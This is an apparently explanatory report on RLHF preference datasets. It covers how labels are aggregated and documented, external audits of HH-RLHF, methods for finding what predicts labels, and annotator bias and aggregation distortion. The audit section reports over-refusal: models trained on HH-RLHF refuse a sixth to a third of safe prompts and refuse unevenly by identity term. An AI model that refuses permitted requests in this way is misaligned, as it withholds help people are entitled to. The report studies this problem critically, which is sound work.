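When several people judge the same pair, the developer has to merge their votes into one label. For HelpSteer3, three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and gave a short reason. Wang and colleagues kept the three votes that agreed most and removed the pair if those votes differed by more than 2. For the remaining pairs, they averaged the three votes and rounded the result.

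Suppose five people vote −3, −3, −2, 1 and 3, and only the three closest votes are kept. Those average −2.67, so the stored verdict is −3, "much better", even though two of the five preferred the other response. *HelpSteer 3*, NVIDIA's public description of the dataset, shows the votes that passed this filter, up to three per pair, but not the others. Reported agreement is high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to the filtering. Assessors can't tell from the released data how often annotators disagreed before the filtering.

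After filtering, the developer decides how much weight to give each part of the data. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, then adjusted the balance between them. Repeating a prompt can also give it more weight. Dolci-Instruct-DPO repeats some of its prompts, and for Apertus 1.5, each repetition got new responses and a new pair. An assessor who removed the duplicate prompts before analysing the data would also remove this weighting.

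The last step, turning the dataset into training pairs, also needs a record. A HelpSteer3 score of 0 is a tie. Wang and colleagues left ties out when they trained reward models. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which loads the dataset for DPO, keeps them and uses the first response as both chosen and rejected. Identical responses have the same log-ratio, so the loss on such a pair stays at 0.693 and the model learns nothing from it. Two developers can therefore both truthfully say they trained on HelpSteer3 even if they used different pairs.

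### Records for AI annotators

If an AI model labels the pairs, the developer should record its prompt in place of the instructions for human labelers, along with the exact version of the model, its settings and how its output was turned into a score. Assessors need the version to run the same judge on new responses. They also need the prompt, because they can learn very little from just the names of the qualities the judge scored.

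Apertus 1.5 is a good example of complete records. The judge was the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B, run at temperature 0. Each score is an average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Few readers would guess the honesty prompt's scale from the word "honesty". It gives a 5 to a correct and confident answer, a 4 to a correct answer that sounds unsure, and a 3 to either "I don't know" or a confident answer with minor errors.

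An assessor who knows both the judge and the response models can also see that the judge may have favored its own writing. It was one of the 24 response models and wrote 21.6% of the chosen responses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this bias.

*Apertus* (2025) explains that the first version of Apertus relied on scores from an outside reward model for less controversial topics. That reward model was trained on 26 million preference pairs, which people and AI models had curated together. Anyone who asks whose preferences shaped Apertus therefore also needs another developer's records of those pairs.

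### Documentation formats

Researchers have proposed standard forms for such records. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, is the most general and lists questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and upkeep. For human labels, the questions cover who did the work, how much they earned, over what period they worked, and whether the raw data still exists alongside the cleaned version.

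In *CrowdWorkSheets*, which deals specifically with human annotation, Díaz and colleagues ask for the precise instructions, the reasons for choosing these annotators, their pay, and how their individual answers relate to the final label. They also ask how annotators could communicate with the people running the project. For InstructGPT, the answer would include the chat room.

Reward Reports, which Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2022, are for systems that learn by reinforcement. In them, the developer records what it is optimising for, why, and how that has changed, so they cover human labels only as part of the definition of the goal. Their most useful feature for preference data is a running log of changes, where a developer would note a revision of the labelling instructions.

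All three produce a document about a dataset or system as a whole. In the landlord example, a developer could fill in every form correctly and mention that the instructions changed, but an assessor still couldn't separate the batches without a version number in each row of the data.

### What public releases include

Chalkidis searched the public documentation of six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions about objectives, annotators, prompts, filtering and publication. Most of the answers came from the early papers. Most questions about annotators and prompts had no answer for OpenAI's models from GPT-4 onwards. Only Anthropic had published the preference data behind any of the six families. Meta reported about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 but did not release them.

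The datasets that are public differ a great deal in what they record.

| Release | Prompts | Responses | What set the label | Detail that affects how to read the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Annotators wrote them during live chats | Anthropic's own models | US-based crowdworkers | Anthropic excluded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally strong |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Public instruction datasets | A pool of models | Ratings by GPT-4 | Developers form pairs from the ratings, often by matching the best response with a random lower-rated one |
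| Tülu 3 (2024) | Public and synthetic prompt sets | A pool of models, including Tülu itself | A GPT judge | The data does not specify which model wrote each response |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | Two collections of user chats | 17 models, listed for the whole dataset | Average of three human votes | The release omits the votes that disagreed most |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | 23 sources, encoded in the identifiers | Two Qwen3 models for about half of the pairs, mostly a pool of 23 for the rest | The model's identity for about half, mostly GPT-4.1 for the rest | About half of the labels are not judgements of individual responses |
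| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | OLMo 3's prompts | 24 models, with each one's share of chosen and rejected responses | Qwen3-235B | The judge also wrote a fifth of the chosen responses |
| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | Mostly its own fine-tuning data | Its own fine-tuned models | gpt-oss-120b, with separate prompts for helpfulness and safety | Safety pairs needed a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1 |

HH-RLHF is well documented for its age. Anthropic published the demographics of its annotators and screenshots of their guidelines. But it deliberately let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so even complete instructions would not show what standard each person applied.

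Recent releases that used AI annotators tend to have fuller records than those that used human ones. An AI annotator's prompt and settings fit on a few pages, and there are no pay, training sessions or private conversations to document.

### Is any human preference data fully open?

Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. In *Lecture 8*, the slides for a related course, Lambert instead says that very few open models do, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples.

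For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA released the response pairs, the votes kept after filtering and the annotators' reasons. Wang and colleagues published the annotation guidelines and filtering rules, and described the vendors' pay policies without giving amounts. The examples in NVIDIA's description have no identifier for the annotator or for the model behind each response, and the discarded votes are missing. HelpSteer3 is not "fully open" if that means an outsider could trace each label back to the votes behind it.

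The other candidates fail in different ways. HH-RLHF has public data and a fairly detailed account of how it was collected, but Anthropic's models are closed. Community Alignment includes the exact instructions and pay rates, but it is a standalone dataset rather than the training record of an open model. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes two annotation guides and a test that annotators had to pass with 90% accuracy, but does not name the firm that recruited them.

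Lambert's stricter claim therefore holds for these releases, but only because "fully" is a demanding standard, and "very few" is the fairer summary. The claim applies only to human data. Apertus 1.5 nearly meets the same standard with an AI annotator, at least for its stored pairs.

Preference data is often kept private partly because of contracts. According to Lambert, data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers from releasing the data, and outsiders normally don't see the detailed instructions. An assessor with access to the records could still read both.

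### Checking the documents against the data

A developer's documents can be incomplete or wrong. The first pretraining run of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model silently left out the high-quality English web text, the mathematics and the code. The files were scattered across personal directories and no single list covered them all, so the launch scripts found only some of them. Xu and colleagues noticed the problem and restarted the training. Documentation based on the plan would have listed data that the first run never used, and preference data can go missing in the same way.

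Published records can also contain small errors. Wang and colleagues report annotators from 77 countries and regions, matching the number of entries in their table of locations. But the table lists the United Kingdom under both GB and UK, and Greece under both GR and EL, so the true number is at most 75. The mistake is harmless, and anyone can find it by reading the table.

Counts are the easiest entries to check. Xu and colleagues started with 259,922 prompts and 24 models, which should give 6,238,128 responses. One model returned nothing for 1,969 prompts, and the judge failed on 251 responses, which leaves 6,235,908, the number of scored responses they report. The project also released the scored responses, so an assessor can count them, rebuild the pairs and rerun the judge on a sample. Matching totals make a careless or invented figure less likely, although they don't show that the scores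 were sensible.

The surviving votes in HelpSteer3 allow similar checks. In one coding example from NVIDIA's description, the votes are −1, −3 and −2. They differ by no more than 2, and their average is −2, as the stored preference should be. The guidelines also say that preferences should follow each response's helpfulness rating, which annotators state in the first sentence of their written feedback. In this example, annotators rated the first response slightly, partially and mostly helpful (2, 3 and 4 out of 5) and the second partially helpful all three times. Both average 3, yet the stored preference is that the first response is "better". The people who wrote the published feedback may not be the ones whose votes survived, which could explain the mismatch. Annotator identifiers would show whether they were the same people.

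An assessor can also compare prompts with the public collections they supposedly came from, but can't use the data to confirm what annotators earned, what training they had or what someone told them in a chat room. That requires invoices, contracts, message logs or interviews. The HelpSteer3 guidelines forbid annotators to copy text from chatbots, and both vendors took measures to prevent it, but the vendors are better placed than anyone reading the dataset to know whether those measures worked.

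## Examining the content of a preference dataset

An assessor who has the preference pairs can check whether the labels reward what the developer says they do. The simplest way is to read a sample. Researchers outside Anthropic did this with HH-RLHF, then trained models on the data to see what the models would learn.

### The audit of HH-RLHF

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the first external audit of a preference dataset, HH-RLHF, in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. The "helpful" part makes up about 73% of the data. For the "harmless" part, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the worse of two responses, and the dataset labels the other one "chosen". The annotators decided for themselves what counted as harm, and they interpreted the task very differently. Some asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if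 it were eating alphabet soup.

To judge the chosen responses in the harmless part, Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations and drew up three categories. They then classified a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations, or about 4,200:

- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The response was harmless only because the model failed. It produced nonsense, repeated the question, asked for more information or did not understand.
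- **Harmful (43.7%).** The model did what the annotator was trying to provoke, or expressed harmful opinions about minorities. The response won because the alternative was worse.

All of these labels could still be correct. An annotator given two harmful responses picked the less harmful one, as instructed. But a developer that said it had trained a model on "harmless" responses would be wrong about nearly half of them.

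The authors classified the conversations themselves and read each one only once, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. For example, when a model answers a provocation by asking what the user means, one reader may see a failure and another a sensible evasion. This uncertainty matters more than the sampling error, which is about 1.5 percentage points either way.

The percentages also describe only the chosen responses. If both responses in a pair contain "I don't understand", DPO teaches the model little about that phrase, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would teach the model to use it.

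### What models learned from HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They picked these because none had been through extensive safety training, so any new tendency to refuse would come from the HH data. They gave each model one pass of fine-tuning on the chosen responses and two passes of DPO with a β of 0.1.

The three versions of the data were the helpful part alone, all of HH, and a filtered version that excluded every example whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The main test was XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts as well as safe prompts that a model might mistake for unsafe ones. The table shows the share of responses counted as refusals.

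| Model | Prompts | Helpful part only | All of HH | Filtered HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Models trained on all of HH refused far more unsafe prompts, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Some of the apparent gain in safety comes from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they also counted responses in which a model apologised for not understanding the question. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of responses from GPT-2 trained on all of HH, and in 0.1% when it was trained on the helpful part alone.

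That fits the large share of failed responses in the data. But the refusal rates are for models that were trained with both fine-tuning and DPO, so they don't show at which stage the models learned to apologise.

Refusals also depended on who the prompt was about. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the data, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues put each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on all of HH refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those with the word "Hispanic", but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

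If the model had learned to associate identity terms with harm, removing those terms from the training data should reduce the refusals. It did for GPT-2 and OPT, but Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts after filtering and fewer unsafe ones. The two favourable results are hard to interpret because filtering also shrinks the dataset and changes its mix of subjects. None of the three versions included a comparison with the same number of examples removed at random, which would have shown how much of the fall in refusals came from having less data.

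All three models are tiny by current standards, and a modern chat model that already refuses harmful requests may react differently to the same pairs. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the work behind HH-RLHF, half of which treated a loss of helpfulness as a consequence of making models safer. The audit still gives good reason to doubt that explanation, because some of the loss from training on this dataset could come from rewarding responses that fail to answer.

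### Finding patterns without a list

Reading thousands of conversations is slow, and an assessor who uses a computer to count features must know which ones to count. The obvious features may not distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses in HH-RLHF average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and that neither length nor similarity could separate them.

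Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the differences without being told what to look for. It has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's vector from the other's gives a vector for how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these difference vectors from a limited set of features. Movva and colleagues train a separate one for each dataset, with 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair.
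3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model reads 300 further pairs and judges which response fits the description better. If its judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature, the researchers drop the feature from the later analysis.
4. A logistic regression estimates how well each remaining feature predicts the label.

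The regression for one feature is:

p(A is chosen) = σ( α + β_f · z + γ · d )

Here z is the strength of the feature in response A relative to response B, d is the difference in their word counts, and α, β_f and γ are numbers fitted to the data. (β_f is unrelated to the β in DPO.) Including d matters because long responses are often chosen, and many features, such as headings and lists, are more common in long responses. With β_f at 0.5, raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A is chosen by about 1.65, which turns an even chance into 62%.

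Across seven datasets, the features predicted labels with an average AUROC of 0.672. A reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B reached 0.766, which Movva and colleagues treat as an estimate of the best achievable score, because people's choices are noisy. Chance is 0.5, so the features achieved roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 of the predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

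The method has a serious weakness in detecting whether responses are accurate. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. In the landlord pair, the method could detect that one response says the deadline depends on location, but it would probably miss that the other makes a false legal claim. An assessor could then wrongly conclude that the annotators were rewarding hedging rather than accuracy.

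### Preferences a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference if the two responses in its pairs consistently differ in that respect, and annotators express the preference if that difference predicts their labels. If both responses to every legal question are cautious, the labels contain no information about caution, even if the annotators care strongly about it.

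The method's first three steps don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to annotate. They also show how much a dataset's content depends on the source of its responses. In two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, one model was told to write four responses to each prompt that expressed diverse values, and these differ more in substance. PRISM's labels would therefore be poor evidence on some questions of value.

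Expressed preferences can mislead too. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the responses brought up sustainability where it had little to do with the prompt, so the annotators were probably penalising irrelevance. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model trained on the labels might still learn to avoid sustainability when someone asks about it.

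#### Conflicts between datasets

A feature that makes a response more likely to be preferred in one dataset can make it less likely to be preferred in another. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the chatbot response they prefer, refusing a request lowers the predicted win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers it by 14. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, and an assessor who analysed only the mixture might see a weak average preference instead of two strong, opposite ones. Annotators within one dataset can disagree in the same way.

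Movva and colleagues also tested whether changing the labels would change what a model learned. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which one response most clearly refused a harmful request and the other complied. A reward model trained on the original data was right on 8.9% of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on the data with reversed labels was right on 46.2%. The paper's headline gain of 37% is the difference between these scores in percentage points. Accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly.

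This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect. But the improved reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The experiment did not include a DPO run, so it doesn't show how much safer a chat model trained on the corrected labels would be.

### One label for several qualities

GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but many developers use a "binarized" version with a single verdict for each pair. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that this version pairs the best-rated of four responses with a random one of the others. The verdict doesn't show which quality led to the higher rating.

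*Helpful or Safe?* examines whose idea of quality these labels represent. The study rescored 500 random pairs with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose reward models matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained to judge safety matched them on only 45.2%. The study concludes that the labels are consistent with one trade-off between helpfulness and safety, and that other reasonable people might make a different one.

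The 45.2% figure is weak support for that conclusion. It is 226 of 500 pairs, where chance would give about 250, and the margin of error is more than four points. A safety scorer would also match the labels about half the time if its scores were unrelated to them, which is quite likely for ordinary prompts that raise no safety issue. A better test would rescore only the pairs in which a helpful response and a safe one diverge. The result does establish that someone who wants safety labels shouldn't assume UltraFeedback provides them, and none of GPT-4's four ratings was for safety.

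For the qualities that GPT-4 did rate, an assessor can look for conflicts in the original scores. *MAPES* (2026), which divides UltraFeedback pairs according to the value on which the two responses differ most, removed pairs in which the chosen response had the lower value score. An assessor should read these pairs first, but they are easy to lose when a developer keeps only the final labels or cleans the data before releasing it.

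### How far written criteria explain the labels

Developers usually state their aims in sentences, and Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2025) puts the content of a preference dataset in the same form. Ordinary constitutional AI has a model apply written principles. The inverse method prompts a language model for principles that would explain the dataset's labels, then checks how well a model following those principles reproduces the labels. The assessor can compare the resulting short list with the developer's guidelines.

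Movva and colleagues compared their own method with Inverse Constitutional AI and report that theirs finds more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences. These include the LMArena preference for unsafe responses, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed. Inverse Constitutional AI also cannot show what a dataset could measure before anyone labels it. The features that Movva and colleagues' method lists may be hard to turn into a statement of values, while the principles that Inverse Constitutional AI lists may make the labeling seem more deliberate than it was.

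Asking annotators for their reasons is only a partial check on either method. Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they preferred a response. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs and had a language model compare each explanation with the four features active in that pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The features therefore capture something the annotators noticed. The remaining cases could be errors by the method or explanations too brief to match any feature.

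Some preferences may be hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 prediction tasks, such as which academic papers win prizes and which jokes get votes. For each task, they trained one model on the texts themselves and another only on the texts' scores for written criteria and automatic checks. They searched for as many useful criteria as they could and estimated the value of those they had missed.

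The criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the full model could predict in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The shortfall tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement. Spangher and colleagues tested many other explanations for the shortfall, but don't claim to have proved that it is tacit knowledge. Their data also consists of real decisions about finished work, which differ from an annotator's quick choice between two chatbot responses. Still, an assessor should expect even a good list of principles to leave some labels unexplained, and shouldn't treat every unexplained label as a mistake or a sign of a hidden aim.

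### Whether the model learns what predicts the label

All of these methods find features that predict labels. It is tempting to infer that a model trained on the data will pick those features up. DPO does reward anything that separates chosen responses from rejected ones, whether or not the developer cares about it. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong such a signal can be when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If a share p of the first model's responses has some feature, and a share q of the second's, then a rule that looks only at that feature guesses the label correctly with probability:

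½ + ½ · |p − q|

If the first model uses bold type in 80% of its responses and the second in 30%, bold type alone predicts the right label 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models won't make bold type less predictive.

About half of the Olmo 3 pairs have this design. When Curci and colleagues generated their own pairs from the same two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer 81% of the time. They then tested other model pairs on school mathematics problems, with a classifier that used formatting but not length. It separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.0 for another.

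DPO fitted the labels from fixed model pairs much more easily than labels from a judge comparing many models' responses, but the easier fit did not produce better models. A small Olmo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks when trained on the judged data and lost 0.1 when trained on the fixed pairs. This suggests that the models were learning style at the expense of quality, but the evidence is indirect because Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences and train again. Wills and colleagues also point out that a model's accuracy at predicting preferences does not by itself show that its responses have improved.

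Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), who work with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tested the inference more directly in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. In a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they recorded which internal features were more active on the chosen responses in Dolci, the Olmo 3 data, than on the rejected ones. They predicted that DPO would strengthen those features in the model's own responses, then ran DPO and compared its responses before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes (an R² of 0.9) for features measured across the dataset, and 58% for features tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

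Dolci contains pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests and, as predicted, the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard tests after DPO. The same happened with three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

These results strongly support inspecting data before training, at least for common features. Goodfire offers its viewer for the Dolci data as a predictive tool, and marks whether each pattern has the same direction in both halves of the dataset. But the researchers sampled their test responses on prompts from Dolci, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about unfamiliar prompts. Checking the predictions also required more than the dataset. According to Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), Goodfire needed intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations, among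 other things.

A model can still learn a feature that has been removed from the data. Bhalla and colleagues found pairs that rewarded fan fiction on questionable subjects and filtered them out by searching for telltale patterns, but DPO still tended to strengthen the behaviour. They suspect that the model had already learned it from a much larger group of examples in the fine-tuning data, and that other, related pairs then brought it out. Their best intervention significantly reduced only one of four such prompt-specific behaviours, which was inventing web links in responses on sensitive subjects.

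Training can even change a model in the opposite direction from what the labels suggest. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study from the MATS research programme, describes running DPO on the harmless part of HH-RLHF with an Olmo 3 model that had already been fine-tuned. The model became less safe, although the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. The study's explanation is that even the chosen responses were far less safe than what the model would have written by itself, which is easy to believe given how many of them Chehbouni and colleagues classed as harmful.

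Chehbouni and colleagues had found, by contrast, that training on HH made models refuse more. The two experiments differ in several ways, including their use of the helpful part of HH and of fine-tuning on chosen responses, but the starting models probably explain much of the difference in results. GPT-2 hardly ever refused, so training could hardly make it less safe. An assessor who wants to predict a dataset's effect should therefore also obtain the checkpoint from just before preference training, run it on a sample of the prompts, and compare its responses with the chosen ones.

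## Annotator bias and disagreement

Reading a preference dataset shows which kinds of response tend to win, but not whether the annotators agreed about them. Direct preference training usually treats each label as a noisy reading of a single preference that all annotators share. That assumption has three parts:

- The shared preference ranks responses consistently, without cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
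- Annotators are interchangeable, so it makes no difference who labels which pair.
- Annotators' errors have nothing to do with the content of the responses.

### What breaks when each part fails

A group can have cyclical preferences even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, so the scores DPO learns depend on which pairs the developer included. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under assumptions about how annotators' rankings vary, that the probability of a cycle among three responses never falls below a fixed minimum. Cycles therefore become more likely as the number of responses grows. If each group of three had a 5% chance of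 forming a cycle, thirty responses would have at least a 40% chance of containing one. Individual annotators can be inconsistent too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports high rates of inconsistency among qualified human evaluators comparing complex, high-quality responses.

If annotators are not interchangeable, the trained model depends on whom the developer recruits. Two groups of careful people could label the same pairs differently, and DPO would train a different model from each set of labels.

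The effect of annotator errors depends on whether they favour one kind of response. In the invented landlord pair, one response is cautious and the other is confident but wrong. Suppose 30% of annotators don't read closely, and 60% of the rest choose the cautious response. If the careless annotators pick at random, the cautious response is still chosen 57% of the time overall. If they all pick the confident one, that figure falls to 42%. Collecting more labels makes either figure more precise, but in the second case DPO still trains the model to prefer the wrong response.

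### A mild majority against a strong minority

Labels can also mislead even when no annotator makes a mistake. Suppose 55% of annotators slightly prefer response A, which gives them a utility of 1, compared with 0 for B. The other 45% strongly prefer B, which gives them a utility of 10, compared with 0 for A. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, A wins 55% of the comparisons, even though B has the higher average utility (4.5 versus 0.55).

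*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that, for any pair, the DPO loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward equals the log-odds of the label. Here, that makes A's implicit reward higher than B's by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. But B has the higher average utility, at 4.5 (45% of 10) compared with 0.55 (55% of 1) for A.

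The small lead has a large effect on the model. With a β of 0.1, a reward difference of 0.20 produces a log-ratio difference of 2.0. A model that initially gave A and B equally often would end up giving A 88% of the time, and the average utility of its responses would fall from about 2.5 to 1.0.

The example assumes that one person's 10 is comparable with another's 1, which is disputable. It also assumes that people always vote for what they prefer. If each person instead voted according to their own Bradley–Terry model, the majority would choose A only 73% of the time, because their preference is weak, while the minority would almost always choose B. B would then win about 60% of the comparisons. Random variation in people's votes can therefore indicate how strongly they feel. It is less informative about very strong preferences, since someone with a utility difference of 5 already votes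 the same way more than 99% of the time.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the model that learns from it, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly high-income students. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits most users but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

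Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a single score with the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, if every pair appears equally often in the data. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the others. It reflects how often people prefer a response, but only indirectly how much they care. The result also applies to DPO under ideal conditions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled labels rank responses by average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response independently, under mild conditions on the variation's distribution. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet these conditions because income affects the value of some responses far more than others. The researchers also show that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They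 caution that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues also train a model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. A low r² suggests that something unrecorded influenced the labels. On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for the helpful part, 0.77 for the harmless part and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions without data on which set each label followed. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively, so an assessor should compare r² values only within one version.

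The mixture also affected safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested scoring models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. A standard model trained only on the harmless part scored the harmful response higher than the harmless one on 3.7% of these prompts. For a model trained on both parts, the figure was 25.1%.

### How much average utility training can lose

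In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how bad the results of pooling can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the model the method trains, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 4 means that some population gets only a quarter of the average utility it could have had.

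In their framework, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A constant, s, multiplies the difference in utility and so sets how reliably people vote for what they prefer. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 5, people who value one response at 1 and the other at 0 vote for the one they value more 99.3% of the time. The formula then gives 2.53, so some populations can end up with only about 40% (1/2.53) of the achievable utility, even with infinitely many votes.

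The proof constructs a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response, and the majority gets a tiny utility from every other response. With the right group sizes, every response wins exactly half its comparisons. The special response has the highest average utility, but no one can identify it from the votes.

When there is no limit on how far training can move the model from its reference, RLHF and DPO have a distortion above this minimum and at most its square, which is 6.4 at s = 5. The distortion can grow exponentially with s once a limit is imposed. In the example that proves this, most people love response C, which the reference model almost never produces, and mildly prefer A to B. A tiny minority loves B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, and the minority's votes give B slightly more wins against C than A gets, so B scores higher than A. Training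 can't make C common without exceeding the limit, so it favours B, even though A would give far more utility on average.

This example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match. An assessor should therefore check which models wrote the responses in the dataset. The distortion has no upper limit if the developer chose the two responses in each pair in a correlated way.

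A different method, Nash Learning from Human Feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion in every setting that Gölz and colleagues study. It searches for a model whose responses do at least as well in head-to-head votes as those of any other model within the same distance of the reference. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how much utility a method loses on an ordinary dataset.

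### Measured biases in human labels

#### Length and formatting

Annotators may prefer longer responses because they like length or because those responses contain more information. To isolate the effect of individual features, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, one at a time. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

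The reward models scored the version with list formatting higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The conflict rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response had list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. Training may therefore turn small imbalances in the labels into much stronger preferences in the model.

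*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) provides more direct evidence because its researchers added the bias themselves. They mixed pairs with false labels into 71,600 ordinary ones. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a response in bold was labeled better than an identical one without bold, and in another 1.4%, a response with a list was labeled better than one without. The resulting reward model scored bold text higher 89.0% of the time and lists higher 92.5% of the time. A model trained with DPO on the same data might behave differently.

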